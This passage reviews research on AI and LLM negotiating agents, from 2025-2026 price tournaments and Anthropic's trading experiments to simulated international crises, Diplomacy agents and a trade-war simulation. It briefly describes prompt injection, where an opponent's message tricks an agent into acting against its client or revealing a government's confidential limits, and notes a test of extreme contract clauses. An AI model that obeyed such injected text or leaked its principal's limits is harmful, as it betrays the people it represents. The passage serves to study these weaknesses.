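The information raised the two sides' combined utility slightly, from 1.096 when neither had the list to 1.148 when both did, with each side's utility measured from 0 to 1. A seller's agent that accommodates the buyer can increase this total, but it leaves its own client worse off. In simple cases, MiCRO avoids this problem without modelling its opponent.

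Cosentino and colleagues also made the agents state, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. The individual turns looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. This seems at odds with the gains from PieArena's planning aid. The results may differ because PieArena's aid carried information and goals from one round to the next, while these statements only shaped the next offer. The two teams used different models and cases, so this explanation is a guess.

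### Conceding too fast and breaking the limit

The price tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues shows concessions in more detail. They paired five models from 2025 (o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) in every combination of buyer and seller, over the same 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in all. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) relays a December 2026 Yale announcement about a study with the same number of negotiations and models. The announcement doesn't name the models, but this is almost certainly the same study. If so, the "leading" models it mentions are more than a year old.

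OpenAI's o3 came out ahead as both seller and buyer. As a seller, it opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded quickly enough to close 95.6% of the possible deals, and took 77% of the gains from those deals. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model and took 47% of the gains, the highest share for a buyer.

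Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst as a buyer. It gave up about two-thirds of its remaining room in each round and ended with 24% of the gains. Despite these concessions, its deal rate of 86.4% was the lowest of the five models. It did better on expensive items, where the wider gap between the two parties' limits allowed for more mistakes. With only five models, it is hard to tell whether fast concessions caused the poor results or a weaker model did several things badly.

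A more basic failure is accepting a deal that is worse than no deal. For a third of the products in the tournament, no price suited both sides, so the agents should have walked away. They usually did, but averages can hide a weakness against tougher opponents. GPT-4.1, the worst seller, agreed to a loss in 2.3% of these cases when averaged over all opponents. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time, even though they were instructed to check every price against that limit. When o3 played both sides, the seller never sold below its limit.

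In PieArena, too, most models respected their reservation values almost every time, but ERNIE 4.5 did so in only 95% of cases. Poor arithmetic may contribute to such failures, since an agent that can't work out what an offer is worth can't reliably compare the offer with its reservation value. GPT-4.1 got its calculations right only 5.4% of the time, while GPT-5.2 got them all right.

An agent can also stay within the market price and still ignore what its client wants. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually sold for $1,000. The agent bought it for $900, though the buyer would presumably have preferred not to buy the phone at that price.

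Training can shift the balance between holding out and closing deals, but it hasn't yet removed the trade-off. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on transcripts of another model's negotiations. This roughly doubled their share of the gains but lowered their deal rates. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored their deal rates but reduced their share of the gains. The researchers blame their reward, which didn't train the models to distinguish sensible refusals from bad acceptances.

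LLM agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an opponent's message contains instructions that trick the agent into acting against its client's interests. But they can resist some cruder tricks. In a small test by Liu and colleagues, a buyer offered the full asking price but added an extreme clause, such as the right to a refund at any time in the next century. Sellers running on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B consistently spotted and refused such clauses.

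### More parties

Each additional buyer or seller gives an agent another set of hidden preferences to estimate and another possible partner to compare. Liu and colleagues measured how much this lowers performance, using a score of up to 100 that mainly rewards large joint gains shared evenly. The score drops quickly, so an even split of two-thirds of the possible gain earns only about 56, before a small deduction for time.

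| Model | Ran out of time, all tasks | Score, one buyer and one seller | Score, larger markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 47.3 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.7% | 30.9 | 23.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 31.5 | 20.0 |

Every model scored lower in the larger markets, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed. Before each message, the agents wrote a private note estimating the other side's limit and tactics. Removing this step from Qwen3-VL-32B lowered its score by 3.5 points with one buyer and one seller and by 5.7 points in larger markets. The note is a simple opponent model, and it seems to matter more when an agent must tell several opponents apart. Part of the drop in larger markets may also come from the wrong buyer and seller pairing up, since the score compares each deal with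 the best deal any pair could have made.

### Unequal agents and missing preferences

Newer models have fixed some of these failures but not all. GPT-5.2 no longer made the arithmetic errors that GPT-4.1 had made, but models released in early 2026 still missed trades in AgenticPay. Stronger models have come out since, and the finding that agents fail to use known priorities comes from older open-weight models, so both results need to be retested on newer models.

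Even if every model improves, people with weaker agents may still lose out to people with stronger ones. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in simulated retail negotiations. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, from December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold employees' real belongings, with a budget of $100 per person. In a run where every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In other runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the people who did worse didn't notice. That makes the problem hard to correct, since people who think a deal was fair have no reason to change agents.

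Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, tested how well agents represent people. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When Anthropic reran the markets dozens of times, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

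In a test of its own product, Anthropic mainly found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about what their owners wanted. Preference elicitation therefore remains a weak point. Language models make it easier to ask people what they want, but after a five-minute chat an agent still has to guess much of it.

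## Do the results carry over to talks between states?

Most of the evidence so far comes from sales, job offers and abstract scenarios. A smaller line of research puts agents into simulated international disputes. Sarit Kraus and Jonathan Wilkenfeld, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, started this research around 1990. Their experiments with human participants are the closest to direct evidence about talks between states.

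### A crisis in which one side gains from delay

*A Strategic Negotiations Model with Applications to an International Crisis* (Kraus and Wilkenfeld, 1993) builds its model around an imaginary hijacking in which Palestinian hijackers force an airliner bound for Israel to land in Cairo and demand the release of prisoners from Israeli jails. Only one of the two bargaining parties is therefore a state. Egypt is a third party, but the model treats its behaviour as fixed and known.

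Israel and the hijackers take turns making offers on how many of 800 prisoners Israel will release. Either side can opt out of the talks, Israel by launching a military rescue and the hijackers by blowing up the plane. Delay always hurts Israel, but it helps the hijackers for the first ten periods, partly because they get more publicity, and then starts to hurt them too.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose Israel would release up to 100 prisoners now rather than attack, and up to 98 one period later. The hijackers gain as much from waiting one period as they would from the release of 5 more prisoners, while Israel loses as much as it would by releasing 8 more.

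- If the hijackers make the first offer, they ask for 100 prisoners. Israel accepts, since it can't do better by attacking or waiting.
- If Israel makes the first offer, the hijackers can reject it and demand 98 prisoners in the next period, which is worth 98 + 5 = 103 to them now. Israel therefore has to offer 104. It can't threaten to attack at once, because in this model a party can opt out only in reply to an offer. By the next period, attacking would be as bad for Israel as releasing 98 + 8 = 106 prisoners now.

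Israel does worse by four prisoners if it goes first, because going first delays its threat. But the terms depend most on how Israel rates an attack compared with a deal. If some terms are better for both sides than opting out, the model predicts an agreement in the first or second period.

That prediction assumes both sides are fully rational, know each other's preferences and keep their commitments. Kraus and Wilkenfeld doubted that people would settle so quickly in a real crisis or even in a simulation. They expected delays when the parties had incomplete information and the third party could change its behaviour.

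### Canada, Spain and the students

In *Resolving crises through automated bilateral negotiations*, Kraus, Hoz-Weiss and colleagues (2008) tested an agent based on a similar model in a simulated dispute between Canada and Spain. In the real dispute, Canada seized a Spanish trawler in March 1995, accusing it of fishing illegally in the North Atlantic. Spain sent a naval vessel, and the two countries settled in April. In the simulation, they negotiate a limit on the total catch, on a scale from 1 to 54. They can also agree on how many Spanish ships Canada will pay to remove, how far Spain will cut pollution, and whether to impose trade sanctions. Either side can opt out by using force, and delay helps Spain but hurts Canada.

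The researchers first had the agent follow the strategy that is optimal against a rational opponent, but people found this frustrating and the talks often failed. The researchers then made the agent more flexible. It now assumed that people would keep their promises, opened with a higher demand than it expected to get, and could accept slightly less than its target. It also watched for threats, and if it expected the other side to opt out, it opted out first.

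Computer science students at Bar-Ilan University played 15 games against each other and 30 against the agent, for extra marks on their final grade. The table gives averages for the games that ended in agreement.

| Canada | Spain | Canada's score | Spain's score | Catch limit | Ships removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 612 | 723 | 23.6 | 13.5 |
| Student | Agent | 599 | 845 | 32.2 | 20 |
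| Agent | Student | 607 | 827 | 31.2 | 20 |

The agent scored significantly higher than the students when it played Spain and about the same when it played Canada. The combined score was significantly higher when the agent took part. Removing ships benefits both countries under the scoring rules, and the agent reached the maximum of 20 every time, while pairs of students stopped well short of it. Each extra unit of catch gives Spain 10 points and takes only 5 from Canada, so a higher catch limit also raised the total. When the agent played Canada, however, the whole improvement went to the student playing Spain, so a Canadian government might see little benefit in using the agent.

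Wilkenfeld's university ran 48 more games, in which politics students played Canada against the agent. The agent scored almost exactly the same as before. The politics students had training in negotiation but scored significantly lower than the computer scientists, with 568 points against 599. Kraus and colleagues suggest that the Israeli computer science students mainly played for points, while the American politics students followed their general sense of how one should negotiate. If so, the lower score isn't clear evidence of worse diplomacy, because the points may have left out things that the politics students thought mattered.

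### Hidden priorities

In the fishing game, each side knew how the other scored every outcome. Wilkenfeld, Barry and colleagues had already built an agent for talks in which neither side knows the other's priorities (*An Automated Agent for Bilateral Negotiations with Bounded Rational Agents*, 2006). The agent did significantly better than people in one role and no differently in the other.

*GPNEG* (Lin, Kraus and Wilkenfeld, 2007) describes the agent, QOAgent, and gives detailed results for a negotiation between England and Zimbabwe over a tobacco treaty. The issues are the size of a global fund for countries that depend on tobacco ($10, $50 or $100 billion), cuts to other aid, trade policy, and a forum on other health problems. There are 576 possible agreements. At the start, failing to agree is worth 150 points to England and −610 to Zimbabwe, and delay strengthens England's position.

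The agent assumes that its opponent is one of three types, which focus on the long term, the short term or compromise. After each message it updates the probability of each type and then acts as if it faced the likeliest one. To choose an offer, it works through every possible deal:

1. It rates the deal for itself and estimates how acceptable the deal is to the opponent.
2. It keeps the lower of the two ratings.
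3. It proposes the deal whose lower rating is highest.

In the earlier two-issue example, this rule would pick the trade, where the lower value is 0.8. Computer science students at Bar-Ilan negotiated once with another student and once with the agent, without knowing in advance which was which.

| England | Zimbabwe | England's score | Zimbabwe's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 331.8 | −92.6 | 239.2 |
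| Agent | Student | 565.1 | −322.6 | 242.5 |
| Student | Agent | 311.5 | 18.5 | 330.0 |

As England, the agent scored 233 points more than the students did, and the students playing Zimbabwe scored 230 fewer, so the total barely changed. Lin and colleagues report a significant joint improvement here, but that finding depends on ranking the agreements instead of adding up points. Although Zimbabwe still did better than it would have without a deal, the agent mostly took value from the side with more to lose from walking away. As Zimbabwe, the agent seemed to raise the total, but its own score wasn't significantly higher than the students'.

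Talks involving the agent ended in full agreement more than 72% of the time, compared with 64% for pairs of students. A government choosing a negotiator would care about both the agreement rate and the agent's higher score as England. The fishing experiment offers more support for the hope that agents will produce treaties that serve both sides better. Both experiments were very different from real talks. The researchers wrote the scoring rules, every participant was a student, and the tobacco summit lasted at most 28 minutes.

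### Alliances among seven powers

Many international negotiations involve more than two parties. Researchers have long studied these through Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to control most of its 34 supply centres. Players need allies to advance, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. Seven players can form 21 pairs, or 120 alliances if larger groups are included.

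Kraus and Daniel Lehmann built Diplomat, an early agent for the game. It estimated its rivals' personality traits, such as their attitude to risk, and used these to judge whether they would keep their promises. It sometimes broke its own promises. According to *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?*, a review by Raz Lin and Kraus, Diplomat played well and most human players couldn't tell which player it was. But the games took so long that the researchers couldn't run enough for a statistical test.

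ANAC's Diplomacy contests used a stricter test, in which the organisers compared the entrants with an agent that never negotiated. De Jonge, Baarslag and colleagues (2019) report in *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* that no entrant in 2017 or 2018 did significantly better than this agent. Their experiments also showed that coalitions and coordination are essential to the game, so the entrants were missing gains that better negotiators could have made.

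Part of the difficulty is probably working out what a deal is worth. Unlike the agents in most ANAC leagues, a Diplomacy player has no utility function that scores every possible deal. The value of a joint attack with one neighbour depends on what the other five powers do next, and an agent that predicts this badly can agree to deals that leave it worse off. Still, the task was not hopeless. IIIA-CSIC's *BANDANA* page, which records the results, lists no winner for 2018 but lists the team of Ryohei Kawata and Katsuhide Fujita as the winner for 2019.

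In 2022 researchers at Meta published Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate planning system. Cicero predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, chose a plan, and then wrote messages that fitted it. In 40 anonymous online games, it negotiated in ordinary language with several people at once and scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

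It's less clear how much of that success came from negotiating. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) later ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, and concluded that Cicero relied more on strategy than on persuasion. The same uncertainty affects later work on language models. *DipLLM* (2025) compares its agent with Cicero in games without negotiation. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) first tests whether a model can play at all without negotiation, then runs games with and without it. According to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), many studies of language models in negotiation look at who wins and pay little attention to the dialogue.

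Diplomacy also differs from most treaty talks because it is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always someone else's loss. The game can test whether an agent chooses good allies and spots betrayal, but it is a poor test of whether the agent can find a treaty that makes every signatory better off.

### A simulated trade war

In a trade agreement, by contrast, everyone can gain. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), LLM agents play six unnamed countries that negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's markets over five simulated years. The program checks each signed deal, carries it out as far as the exporters' capacity allows, and updates the countries' economies. The final score combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and whether countries met their supply targets.

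A deal between two countries also affects the others. Suppose a country buys 60% of its machinery from A and 40% from B, then promises C a 30% share. The program shrinks the other shares in proportion, so A falls to 42% and B to 28%. A and B had no say in the deal, and both now have a reason to seek new terms.

A simple rule-based agent reached agreement only 35% of the time and scored 46.9 out of 100. An agent with ordinary prompting, running on GPT-4o-mini, reached agreement 75% of the time and scored 57.1. Kong and colleagues' own agent, which remembers how past deals turned out, reached agreement 85% of the time and scored 68.8. The researchers conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to a deal's real value. Their results support this only in part, because the five agents they tested rank in the same order on both measures, although the gaps between them differ in size. The rise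 from 35% to 75% agreement came with about 10 more points in the score, while the rise from 75% to 85% came with almost 12.

The researchers' agent also needed practice. Over 20 rounds its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version with no memory between rounds reached 65.2. Governments can't repeat the same trade war 20 times. The program carries out every valid deal as far as capacity allows, so no country can sign an agreement and then ignore it. Kong and colleagues say TradeWar isn't intended to model real diplomacy.

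### Four obstacles, applied to governments

In 2017, Baarslag and colleagues named several obstacles to letting agents negotiate for people: finding out what the user wants, describing the negotiation accurately, handling long-term relationships, and earning trust. Their examples include household energy, data privacy and business contracts. They don't discuss delegating talks between governments, so most of what follows extends their argument.

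**Preferences.** An agent for a government first needs to know whose preferences count. Suppose one ministry puts a weight of 0.8 on issue A and 0.2 on issue B, and another has the reverse weights. A deal that wins all of A and gives up all of B is worth 0.8 to the first ministry and 0.2 to the second. An agent that averages their weights values the deal at 0.5, the same as an even split, so it has no reason to prefer either. Choosing between the two deals is a political decision, and asking the ministries better questions about their preferences won't settle it. The experiments with students avoided this problem because the researchers gave each country a single set of scores.

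Some values may also be hard to score. Baarslag and colleagues note that people can reject an agreement that mixes material benefits with sacred values, even if each part looks acceptable on its own. An additive utility function can't represent that reaction. The study they cite for this is about the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, which is as close as they come to interstate talks.

Baarslag and colleagues warn that an agent's results can be only as good as its description of the negotiation, and they expect users to need experts to write that description. Diplomats would have to write it while the negotiation changes, since either side may add an issue or link the talks to another dispute. They would also have to give the agent their government's real limits. These are among the most valuable secrets in a negotiation, and an opponent might use prompt injection to get an LLM agent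 to reveal them. Secrecy also makes testing harder, because researchers can't easily check an agent against the confidential positions in past talks.

Baarslag and colleagues point out that parties in a long-term relationship can exchange a concession now for one later, which allows trades that a single meeting wouldn't. States meet often, so they could benefit a lot. But the researchers also warn that future needs are uncertain and that preferences change over time. An election, for example, can suddenly change a government's preferences.

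Another difficulty is that states can break their promises. The 1993 model assumes that commitments are enforced, and the fishing agent assumed that people would keep even non-binding promises. In that game, Spain lost 25 points if it cut pollution by 50%, so a player who cared only about Spain's score would have promised the cut and then not made it. Students may be more honest than that, and governments sometimes are too. But an agent that assumes promises will be kept is risky when the stakes are high and no court can enforce the deal.

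**Trust.** Baarslag and colleagues say that an agent representing a group, such as a union or a company, must be able to refer decisions to a higher authority, and the same surely applies to a government. They also want agents to explain the likely consequences to their users while staying unpredictable to opponents. A private user can receive such an explanation in confidence, but a government may have to justify its position to parliament and the public, where the other side will hear it too.

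### Preparing negotiators or replacing them

Negotiation researchers have said little about whether states should delegate talks to agents. Those who built agents for international scenarios mostly intended them for other uses. In 1993 Kraus and Wilkenfeld wanted a simulation for training negotiators and running experiments. Lin and colleagues offer their tool for training and decision support, and state that they don't intend it to replace human negotiators. In their review, Lin and Kraus mention nuclear disarmament as an example of a complex negotiation and allow that agents might replace people in some situations, but they don't say that disarmament talks should be one of them.

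More recent work makes no bolder claims. In 2026 Kong and colleagues warned that people could misuse better bargaining methods in diplomacy, and said that their simulation isn't meant for policy recommendations. None of the researchers set out to compare delegation with other uses, so these statements aren't a considered case against it. The experiments also left out serving diplomats and therefore can't show how professionals would perform against an agent or what they would be willing to delegate to one.

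Using an agent only to prepare for talks avoids several of the obstacles above. A diplomat could rehearse against an agent that plays different versions of the other side, or ask it to search for trades like the unused ship removals in the fishing game. If the agent gets the other government's priorities wrong, the diplomat can still notice and change course. Diplomats would still have to protect any confidential positions they entered into the system, and a bad simulation could make them overconfident. The evidence for training is indirect, because the experiments in *GPNEG* measured how well the agent bargained, not whether students negotiated better after practising with it.

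Mediation is a more ambitious use. If both governments told an agent their priorities in confidence, it could look for deals near the Pareto frontier without revealing either side's limits to the other. Sycara's PERSUADER worked with both sides of a labour dispute in a similar way. QOAgent's rule of favouring deals that neither side rates badly might also suit a mediator, and Lin and colleagues note that it shares some properties with mediators' methods. But each government would have to trust the agent to keep its secrets and not favour the other side. Each would also have a reason to misstate its priorities to get a better deal.
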